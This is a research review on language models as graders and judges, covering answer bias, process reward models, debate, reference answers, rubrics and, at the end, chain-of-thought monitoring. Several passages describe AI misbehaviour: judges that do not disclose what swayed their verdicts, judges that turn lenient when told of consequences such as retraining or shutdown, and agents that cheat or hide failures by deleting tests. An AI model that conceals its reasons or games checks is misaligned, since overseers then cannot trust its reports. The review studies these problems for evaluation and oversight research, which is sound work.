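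| Solution | gpt-oss-20b: standard | gpt-oss-20b: unusual | Qwen3-14B: standard | Qwen3-14B: unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: accepted | 98.3% | 24.4% | 93.9% | 16.1% |
| False step, wrong answer: rejected | 98.1% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.1% |
| False step, right answer: rejected | 98.3% | 72.0% | 83.1% | 73.9% |

Restoring the right answer did not make these models more likely to accept a false step. The test is somewhat easier than it looks because restoring the answer creates a second error, as when 2x = −10 leads to x = −6 instead of x = −5. Still, gpt-oss-20b caught almost all the explicit errors in standard solutions with the right answer, which suggests that its trouble with Sun and colleagues' solutions depends heavily on the type of flaw.

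On harder material, what models are told about the answer does affect how they judge the steps. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models physics solutions, each with a reference answer described as known to be correct, and warned them that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers then replaced the true reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer. The models reported errors 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true reference answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference answer.

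The researchers also paired 50 sound solutions with false reference answers, and reports of errors rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the new reports, the models placed the supposed error in a middle step. A model that trusts the reference answer has good reason to suspect an error somewhere, but these models identified specific errors that did not exist. Because the solutions stayed the same, this result is stronger evidence for answer confirmation than the changes to internal values.

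Steps in the equations are easier for a grader to check than steps in the physics questions. A model can verify 2x = −12 directly, but it may be unable to verify a claim in advanced physics and may instead rely on whether the conclusion seems right. The right answer may also influence the verdict more when solutions are shuffled or shortened, because these often contain no false statement.

### Flawed or merely terse

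In another of Sun and colleagues' problems, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he travels between the stops. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 miles, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission, treated the subtraction as something the student had done without writing it down, and gave full marks.

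Sun and colleagues count this as a failure. Yeadon and colleagues would not count the omission as an error, because their rules don't treat a plausible claim as false just because its justification is incomplete. Their approach seems more reasonable for a subtraction that almost any reader can fill in. Excusing an error that undermines the rest of the argument would be much less reasonable. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), the case for giving a proof a high mark rested on the claim that the student had implicitly corrected a faulty definition, but nothing in the proof supported that claim.

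Sun and colleagues describe people's accuracy on solutions with missing steps as close to chance, meaning that people marked down roughly half of them. But people marked down only 16.9% of sound solutions, so they did notice a difference. The result looks more like disagreement over whether an omission deserves a lower mark than like guessing.

The grading instructions leave room for that disagreement. They list "logical leaps" as a reason for a grade of 1, but define a grade of 3 as answering every part "accurately and completely", which Henry's solution arguably does. None of the six worked grading examples has a missing step. One shows a shuffled solution with a grade of 1, so models that gave shuffled solutions full marks contradicted a clear example.

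This ambiguity could explain all the failures of the best models. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to about 166 broken solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 211, both fewer than the 228 solutions in the set with missing steps. The ambiguity can't fully explain GPT-5's result, because even if GPT-5 missed every omission, it must also have missed at least a third of the other flaws. Sun and colleagues also gave four open models a shorter instruction to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if the answer was right, and those models still did badly.

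The threshold matters less than the definition of full marks. A grade of 2 is for minor errors, so a serious flaw should arguably get a 1 or a 0. A stricter threshold would change little for most models, because they rarely gave a 2 to a broken solution. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 2 to 19.9% of the broken solutions, so its accuracy would drop by that much.

Making graders stricter can also lead them to reject sound solutions. On unusual equations, gpt-oss-20b rejected 72.0% of the solutions with a false step and a right answer, but also 75.6% of the sound ones, so it could not tell them apart. After Mazdarani and Toxtli trained the models on examples with written explanations, gpt-oss-20b became better at separating the two, accepting 94.7% of the sound unusual solutions and rejecting 56.7% of the flawed ones. Qwen3-14B mostly became lenient, accepting 85.6% of the sound ones but rejecting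 only 10.6% of the flawed ones. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which uniformly adjusting a verifier's internal activations improves either its detection of errors or its recognition of correct steps.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to train other models or to choose between solutions. Such a model should be less influenced by the final answer. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and one model that grades whole solutions. They counted a solution as rejected by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B if any step scored below 0.5.

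This model rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers and broken reasoning. The other three models rejected fewer of the solutions with broken reasoning, with the lowest rate at 41.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. It rejected only 20.7% of sound solutions, so it did detect many of the omissions, although Sun and colleagues describe 49% as chance level.

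Step-by-step scoring is poorly suited to detecting omissions because a missing step can't receive a low score. To detect one, the scoring model would have to penalise the next step for not following from what came before. Sun and colleagues suggest that process reward models give too little weight to that earlier context.

Sun and colleagues also suspect the training labels. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a language model continue from each step many times, then label the step by how often these continuations reach the right answer. Suppose a solution to the apple problem leaves out 12 × 15 = 180 and begins with 180 − 30 = 150. A good model will reach 150 nearly every time, so the step gets a high score despite the gap. The process reward model would then learn to accept gaps that a strong solver can repair. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training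 a model with different labels.

### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

Labels of this kind measure a step's effect on the outcome, which may not be visible in its wording. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether judges could identify the steps that had an effect. They let a model continue 50 times from each point in its own trace and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. A step's importance, or advantage, is the change it makes:

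A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. The step's advantage is the difference between the two, so a rise from 60% to 90% is an advantage of 0.3. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Similar sentences can have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and its chance of reaching its final, correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

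In the main test, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. Untrained judges with up to 32 billion parameters did better than chance but fell far short of the limit set by measurement noise. Du and colleagues then trained models to predict importance and checked the 0.5% of steps that each ranked highest. In solutions with wrong answers, 55–60% of those steps were consequential for the stronger models. In solutions with right answers, only 8–16% were, although measurement noise would have allowed about 72%.

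The difference may arise partly because solutions with wrong answers often go wrong in the step that states the final answer, which a judge can find without understanding the rest. These results suggest that a judge reading a correct solution has little basis for saying which steps led the model to the answer. They don't show that judges can't recognise invalid reasoning, since a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage if the model would have supplied it anyway.

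### Withholding the answer

One way to keep a right answer from distracting a grader from the steps is to hide it. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) do this in *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* for questions about images that contain text, such as receipts and timelines. A program scores the final answer, and GPT-5.4 separately scores the reasoning without seeing the final-answer line or the answer key. GPT-5.4 gives one point each for using the right kind of reasoning, basing claims on the image, including the necessary steps and not inventing information.

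On 300 examples, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.934 with the majority view of three doctoral students. This is good evidence that a judge can score reasoning without the final-answer line, but it doesn't show how much hiding the line helps, which would require scores from the same judge with the answer visible. Sun and colleagues did not test hiding the line on their broken solutions either.

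Removing the last line may not hide the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model has to find the earliest date by which a laboratory network met three conditions. Its last remaining step gives the answer as the latest of three listed dates, so a judge can still see what the model concluded. The last step of the reference solution also contains the correct answer. Removing every such step would hide the answer better, but it would also create the kind of gap that the judge is supposed to detect. A capable judge could also solve the problem itself and compare its results with the steps.

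The method also takes more work. Li and colleagues prepared reference steps for all 1,500 questions, showing the judge which steps were necessary. Without these, a grader has to decide whether an omission matters, and people and models disagreed about this in Sun and colleagues' test.

Hiding the answer also removes useful evidence, since a wrong answer usually means the reasoning is flawed. Yeadon and colleagues tested a related change, withholding the reference answer but leaving the solution's own answer visible. Eight models averaged a balanced accuracy of 63.7% without the reference answer and 79.6% with it. With the reference answer, they caught 29.9 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, they caught 8.3 points fewer, though the confidence interval runs from a loss of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0. Withholding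 the reference answer therefore reduces detection most for solutions with wrong answers, which a separate check of the answer would already catch.

When reasoning and answers are scored separately, reasoning can get full marks even if the answer is marked wrong. All 18 models that Li and colleagues tested scored higher on reasoning than on answers, by 8.8 points on average. In the laboratory example, the judge gave the reasoning full marks, but the model answered 16 March and the answer key gave 22 March. One condition was a capacity of at least 1,000 tests a day, and the model quoted a timeline entry for 16 March that gave a new capacity of up to 2,000. If the quotation is accurate, the model's answer seems right and the key wrong. In that case, a judge that had seen the key might have marked down sound reasoning.

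## Whether the judge reasons, has a reference answer or hears both sides

A judge can read the reasoning behind an answer, write its own reasoning before giving a verdict, or do both. Tu and colleagues' judges could read a trace but had to reply with one word, while Sun and colleagues' graders read a solution and then wrote at length before grading it. An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer or arguments for both sides. Any of these might keep a fluent but wrong trace from misleading the judge, but each can also cause other errors.

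### Errors on problems the judge could solve

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models as judges, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human experts. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary math problems that it could solve on its own.

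Zheng and colleagues tested this on 10 mathematics questions. They had GPT-4 judge answers from two much weaker models, shown in both orders for a total of 20 judgments, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| What GPT-4 did | Wrong answer called correct |
|---|---|
| Judged with the ordinary instructions | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, then judged | 6 of 20 |
| Judged with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

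Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference answer by solving each problem without seeing the two answers being judged, then put its solution in the judging prompt. The reference therefore gave GPT-4 no knowledge that it lacked. When GPT-4 solved the problem with the two answers in its context, it often repeated their mistakes exactly. In the apple problem, a judge that has just read "180 + 30 = 210" might repeat the addition in its own working, whereas a judge that works without seeing the answer would get 150.

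With only 10 questions, the difference between 6 and 3 errors could easily be chance. The drop from 14 is much harder to dismiss.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge's own solution is useful only if it is right. *LiveBench* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and found its error rate far too high for a benchmark. The paper makes an exception for judges that are given the true answer. GPT-4 Turbo is weak by current standards, so the result now matters mainly for questions at the limit of what a judge can solve.

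Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better judges. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of other models, and scored them on pairs with exactly one right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy as a solver and as a judge was 0.80 on competition mathematics, 0.71 on exam questions in many subjects and 0.90 on programming.

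The same study measured what happens when the judge has made the mistake:

harmful self-preference = (times the judge prefers its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer is wrong and the other is right)

For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the best solvers, this was 86% in mathematics and 73% on the exam questions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence in strong models. Selection may explain some of it, because a strong model probably makes its few mistakes on problems where the error is hard to see. Writing long reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference.

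This is a risk for Zheng and colleagues' method. If the judge's own solution is wrong, using it as the reference will push the judge to reject correct answers and accept answers with the same mistake. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models false reference answers, the models reported errors in many sound physics solutions, which suggests that the effect can be strong.

### Reasoning before the verdict

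In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that small judges are much more accurate when they reason first. They tested three Qwen3 models with and without a thinking block on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. They showed each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
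|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

All three models gained about 20 points on the reasoning questions. On safety, the largest gained 3.5 points and the other two gained almost nothing. Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter model use about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven worked judgments in its prompt used about eight times as much and raised its average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for thinking.

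Thinking also made this judge harder to distract. When the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, 92% of the judge's verdicts were consistent when it used thinking, compared with 87% when it didn't. When another model had padded the worse response, the figures were 83% and 74%.

The gains were smaller in Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which measures how often judges contradict themselves. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders, and its instability score is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts differed. On a hard set, where one model had written all six answers, the most stable judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.250, compared with 0.072 on an easier set. More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b more consistent, but Feng and colleagues call the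 improvement minor.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer. But across the 13 judges in the study, the less consistent ones also made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Reasoning sometimes seems to make judges worse. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores for translations and summaries with human ratings. On translations from English to German, the correlation was 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3 but 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. The correlation for OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.47 at low reasoning effort to 0.58 at high effort, but more effort made almost no difference to its scores for summaries. The o3-mini comparison is better evidence on the amount of reasoning, because R1 and V3 also differ in their training.

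The results for competition mathematics are also mixed. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used two sets of human-graded solutions, from the Putnam competition and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Letting judges reason freely often made their grades less consistent and did not significantly change their performance. Structured reasoning, in which the prompt constrains how the judge works through the solution, restored agreement with human graders and often improved on it. The pattern was strongest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

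### Why the results differ

The kind of judgment may be part of the explanation. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, gains were largest and most consistent on questions where a judge can work out which response is right. A grade on a scale also depends on the standard, such as how many points to deduct for a gap in a proof. A judge that reasons freely may arrive at a different standard each time, even if it finds the same gap.

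Feng and colleagues had judges write their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced instability by 16.1%, more than extra reasoning did. On safety questions, a written rubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues say that rubrics did better across model sizes, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% when it used a rubric.

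The prompts may explain some of the remaining differences. In the translation test, every model had to list the errors and rate their severity before scoring, so DeepSeek-V3 was already doing structured analysis, and R1 added free reasoning to it. That would make R1's poor result consistent with the mathematics study, but o3-mini improved with the same prompt.

The task alone also doesn't predict whether reasoning models will judge better. On checking a summary's facts against the original article, which seems well suited to step-by-step reasoning, R1 did much better than V3 (0.57 against 0.33), but o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini (0.24 against 0.43). How developers trained each model to reason may matter as much as whether it reasons.

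### Reference answers and marking schemes

Giving the judge a reference answer has helped more consistently. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, the most reliable method was to have the judge compare the student's solution directly with a reference in a single pass. This method ranked among the top three for all five models tested and first for three of them.

But a judge needs some ability to use a reference. Jayarao and colleagues turned thinking off and gave their judges a reference response written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 85.7% on reasoning questions and from 60.1% to 70.3% on difficult chat, though both gains were smaller than those from thinking. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%.

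A marking scheme sets how many points each part of a solution is worth, so its wording affects how solutions are graded. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write marking schemes from several reference solutions. The first versions were not good enough for several problems. Small faults in phrasing often misled the judges and were a major source of their disagreement with human graders.

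### How much prompts, scales and models matter

The largest comparison of these choices, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), tested 10 reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very difficult questions. Combining each model with three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 judge designs. Every judge had the verified answer.

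Average accuracy was 96.5%, partly because of how Vaugrante and Hagendorff decided which verdicts were right. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, they took the majority verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which all 60 designs agreed. The average therefore could not have been lower than about 90%, even if the judges had shared many errors.

The share of the judges' errors that were false acceptances varied much more than their accuracy. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, which had detailed instructions and examples. Switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points.

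These changes affect a large share of the errors but few of the verdicts. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the longer prompt replaced roughly six false acceptances with false rejections. The choice of model mattered far more on the 47 answers where the designs disagreed most. Two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 36.5% of those answers.

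Accuracy at low and medium reasoning effort differed by an average of only 0.1 points. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because a judge with the verified answer mostly has to decide whether two answers match. The study also had no condition without reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the gains that Jayarao and colleagues found.

The rating scale can also affect scores. Other judges in the same study rated how toxic sentences were, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale in the prompt moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges gave especially high ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Model rankings also depended on the design. GLM-5.3 ranked first out of ten models in four designs and ninth in two others.

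Such differences make it risky to compare acceptance rates between studies of visible reasoning. Tu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, for example, used different prompts and ratings. The change within each study, with the prompt held fixed, is more informative than the difference between the two studies.

### What judges leave out of their explanations

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanation reveals what influenced its verdict. The study used false labels about each response's source or author, and the same false dates as *The Silent Judge*, 2025 and 1950. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped.

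The table shows the date-label results for five of the judges. "Shift" is the change in how often a judge chose the first response when that response's label changed from old to new. "Mentioned" is how often the judge's explanation referred to the date.

| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
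| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Labels attributing the response to a human or a language model also affected verdicts, though GPT-4o's shift on factual questions was only 6 points. Judges mentioned these labels at most about 2% of the time.

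Preferring a newer explanation of a factual matter can be reasonable, since an old one may be out of date. In the factual set, the judges' failure to mention the date is therefore more striking than the shift, because the date would have been a respectable reason. It is harder to see why a date should affect which story is better.

Marioriyad and colleagues tested short justifications, not reasoning before a verdict. They asked judges for the chosen response and then a concise reason. If the judges followed that order, the reason could not have affected the choice. A concise reason also has to leave most things out.

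Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, examined reasoning that came before the verdict. Three judges labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some conditions, the judges were told in an added sentence of the system message that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

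The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change was in how a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model labelled 150 subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when given no statement about consequences and 23.3% when given the statement about deployment, a difference of about 15 responses. The other two judges' rates on the same responses fell by 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the statement.

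The shift toward leniency is fairly consistent, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. Their count of 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 includes those with no change. Their test also treats the comparisons as independent, although each judge's three conditions share one baseline run. If that run happened to be strict, all three comparisons would look lenient. This could explain part of the effect for the DeepSeek reasoning model, which sampled its answers randomly.

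A keyword search of this model's 4,560 traces from the conditions with a statement found no mention of consequences. In most cases the verdict probably didn't change, so there was no influence to disclose, but the search found no mention in the traces with a changed verdict either. Keywords can miss unusual wording, and a missing mention doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Still, reading the traces would not have revealed the problem. Hao and colleagues' models also didn't give the planted reasons for their lists, even though the text was in their own thinking blocks.

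### Debate and one-sided advice

The reasoning behind an answer normally supports only that answer, so a judge that reads it gets only one side of the argument. Researchers studying how weak judges could supervise stronger models compare this setup with debate, in which two models argue for different answers and the judge decides between them.

In the apple problem, a judge that checks only the arithmetic might accept 210 from a one-sided adviser. In a debate, the opponent would argue for 150 and point out that the grocer removes the apples. The judge then only has to decide whether "removes" means adding or subtracting, which is easier than finding the mistake without help.

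Comparisons between the two depend on how often the adviser is wrong, because a judge that always accepts the adviser's answer is right exactly as often as the adviser.

Two studies from 2024 reported promising early results for debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models that could read a story argued before a judge that could not read it. Language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

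*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than one-sided advice on all of them when the adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

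Debate has mostly done badly in later tests as a grading method. *Rethinking LLM Judges* lists it among the methods that consistently did worse than simpler ones. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, in which several copies of one model discuss the answers in roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. With ChatEval, Qwen3-4B's instability score rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easier set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set.

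For the larger Qwen3-30B, discussion raised instability on the easier set but seemed to lower it on the hard set, from 0.649 to 0.518. This improvement is doubtful because, in the study's main results, the same model scored 0.413 on the hard set without discussion, which is lower than both figures.

These results don't refute the earlier ones, because ChatEval is a different kind of debate. Its agents had no opposing answers to defend, and since they were copies of one model given the same text, none knew anything the others didn't. Simple voting worked better. When Feng and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of three different models, instability was 2% to 13% lower than for the best single model.

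Another way to hear every side is to argue for each possible grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* does this with a method called MABGrader. A model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as the judge and rates how fair a justification is, from 1 to 5, which the method converts to a number between 0 and 1. At each round t, the method chooses the grade g with the highest value of

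μ̂_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where μ̂_g is the average rating of grade g so far and N_g is the number of times the judge has rated it. The constant c, set to 0.25 in the main tests, controls how much attention goes to grades with few ratings. In round 9, a grade with one rating gets a bonus of about 0.52. By round 16, a grade with four ratings gets about 0.29. The judge therefore spends most of its effort on the grades that still look plausible.

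On Olympiad proofs, writing a justification for each possible grade improved agreement with expert grades by 26.4% over an earlier grading method, ProofGrader, and reduced the grading error by 14%. It also did better than taking the most common of 16 separate grades, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The justifications don't respond to one another, so this isn't a full debate. But each grade is defended with equal skill, so fluent writing should give no grade much of an advantage.

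### Which combinations the studies cover

The studies cover only some combinations of showing the judge reasoning, having it reason for itself and giving it a reference answer. An evaluator deciding whether to show reasoning to a judge would ideally have results for all of them.

| Study | Judge's own reasoning | Reference answer | Reasoning behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | None | None | Shown and hidden |
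| Cai and colleagues | With and without | None | Shown and hidden |
| *Gaming the Judge* | Shorter and longer | None | Original, rewritten and hidden |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Not compared | True, false and none | Always shown |
| Jayarao and colleagues | With and without | With and without, but only for judges that didn't think | Not compared |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Low and medium effort | Always given | Not compared |

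The most studied combination is a judge that reasons and is also shown the model's reasoning. Results from Cai and colleagues and from *Gaming the Judge* suggest that having the judge reason before its verdict is at most a partial defence.

None of these studies compared showing the reasoning with hiding it when the judge had a reference answer. With a reference, the reasoning should make little difference to whether the judge accepts a short answer such as 150. It could matter more when the answer and the reference are worded differently, because the reasoning might show that they are equivalent or persuade the judge that they are. It could also help when the reference is wrong, as it may have been in Li and colleagues' laboratory example.

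The evidence on debate has a similar gap. The judges in the 2024 studies read arguments that models had written to persuade them, which may affect a judge differently from an ordinary reasoning trace. A direct test would give the judge two traces for the same question, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and compare its verdicts with those it reaches after reading only one of the traces.

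The studies of unacknowledged influences didn't vary visible reasoning either. Marioriyad and colleagues used labels, and Gupta and colleagues used statements about consequences, so their results don't show whether a judge that changes its verdict after reading a trace would mention the trace as the reason.

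## What evaluators and laboratories show their judges in practice

Evaluators need to show a judge different material depending on whether they want to check an answer, assess the reasoning, or detect misbehavior by an agent. Developers who train a model on the judge's scores also have to deal with the model adapting to whatever the judge is shown.

### Scoring answers and agents

When questions have short answers, evaluators often use a program instead of a judge. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) used one to label answers as right or wrong. For maths, the program takes the last boxed expression in the output and tests whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 matches 0.5. For HotpotQA, it requires an exact match, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. Fluent reasoning can't affect these labels, but the answer's wording and formatting can. For example, "USA"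 would fail to match "the United States". In one test on competition maths, grading errors limited how far Gu and colleagues could lower the error rate.

An agent's record has more parts to show or hide. In *Gaming the Judge* and Advani's study, the judges normally saw the full record, including the agent's own words, and both report which parts they removed in each comparison. If evaluators report only that the judge saw "the trajectory", readers can't tell whether that included the reasoning, and so can't tell which errors to expect.

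### Two protocols for scoring reasoning

Two protocols from 2026 show the judge a trace in order to score the reasoning, but they ask different things of it.

*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to shorten a model's reasoning without damaging it. Once the model has reached the same trial answer at several steps in a row, the method makes words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" less probable. A large Qwen model judged the quality of the shortened reasoning, given the problem, the reasoning and the stated answer. It was told not to solve the problem, to treat the answer as a claim rather than a reference, and not to invent missing arguments. It wrote a one-sentence rationale, then gave four scores from 10 to 100.

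The table compares some of these scores, from 60 competition problems, with accuracy on the full set of 500. DEER and Answer Convergence are earlier methods that cut the reasoning off. DEER does this when the model is confident in a trial answer, and Answer Convergence does it when successive trial answers agree.

| Method | Accuracy | Completeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
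| Full reasoning | 92.3% | 91.0 | 90.2 | 60.5 | 89.8 |
| CALM (milder version) | 92.5% | 94.5 | 92.3 | 62.7 | 94.0 |
| DEER | 89.8% | 78.5 | 81.3 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| Answer Convergence | 63.6% | 28.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 19.8 |

The judge seems to have scored more than whether the answers were right. DEER was only 2.5 points less accurate than full reasoning, but its justification score was 13.5 points lower. If accuracy was similar on the 60 problems, most of that drop must come from solutions with the right answer. This is encouraging because Sun and colleagues' graders often excused gaps in such solutions. But reasoning that breaks off abruptly may be easier to mark down than a solution with one step missing, and the scores don't show the judge's error rates. With so few problems, CALM's small advantage over full reasoning could also be due to chance.

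Gu and colleagues gave their judge only the question and the reasoning, and it replied with one letter, Y or N. They weighted each trace's vote by the probability of Y. Suppose three traces for the apple problem end in 210 and two end in 150. If the judge gives Y a probability of 0.2 for each of the first three and 0.9 for each of the other two, 210 gets 0.6 votes and 150 gets 1.8. The system answers 150 with a confidence of 1.8 / 2.4, or 75%. If the judge also gives the three wrong traces 0.9 each, 210 wins with 60%.

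The system declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, which Gu and colleagues set using 200 questions with known answers. For a target of at most 10% confident errors, the rule allows an error rate of 0.10 − 0.90/200 on these questions, or 19 errors. This limits the damage from a poor judge. If fluent mistakes often fool the judge, the system has to decline more questions to stay within the target. The guarantee holds only on average and only if new questions resemble the original 200.

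Gu and colleagues describe the judge's task as assessing the quality of the reasoning, but the maths prompt also asks whether the reasoning "leads to the right final answer", and the trace normally contains a final answer. The score therefore mixes the soundness of the reasoning with the correctness of the answer, which Liu and colleagues tried to keep separate.

For HotpotQA, Gu and colleagues also withheld the passages that the model had read. They argue that checking facts against a source is a different task, and that including the passages would make judging more expensive. But they ask the judge whether the answer is "well-supported", and a judge without the passages can't tell when a trace misquotes them. The traces were also tidier than usual, because Gu and colleagues told the models to write a clean sequence of steps. For maths, they banned self-corrections and words such as "wait",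 which removed signs of doubt that a judge might have used.

### What the trace adds to monitoring

A monitor is a judge that looks for misbehaviour. An agent's actions show what it did, and its trace may show why. For example, an agent that deletes a test file could be tidying up or hiding a failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it says so in its chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that the reasoning is also available before the model acts, so a monitor may be able to raise an alarm in time.

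These advantages depend on what the model writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, such as a user's guess, and having a monitor check whether the trace acknowledges it:

score = min(share of traces that acknowledge the guess / share of answers due to the guess, 1)

Suppose a model answers 210 in 20% of runs without the guess and in 80% with it. At least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75%, are due to the guess. If 60% of the traces that end in 210 acknowledge the guess, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

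A monitor that marked every trace as containing an acknowledgement would get a perfect 1, so this score should be reported with a false alarm rate. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six reasoning models and found that monitors frequently raised false alarms, classing harmless traces as problematic.

Some tests in the evaluations that Guan and colleagues released in 2025 penalize a monitor both for missing bad cases and for flagging harmless ones. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these evaluations on 12 models. In one, a task lacks information the model needs, and the monitor predicts from the trace whether the model will admit this or give a misleading answer. The monitor doesn't see the final answer, because it could then judge the outcome without using the trace. A separate grader reads that answer and supplies the correct label.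 The score is the square root of sensitivity × specificity, where sensitivity is the share of bad cases the monitor flags and specificity is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

Developers have begun to report such results for their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models at similar output lengths, because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. It also uses one set of responses to choose questions on which the added text changes the answer, and a fresh set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions where the effect was large by chance.

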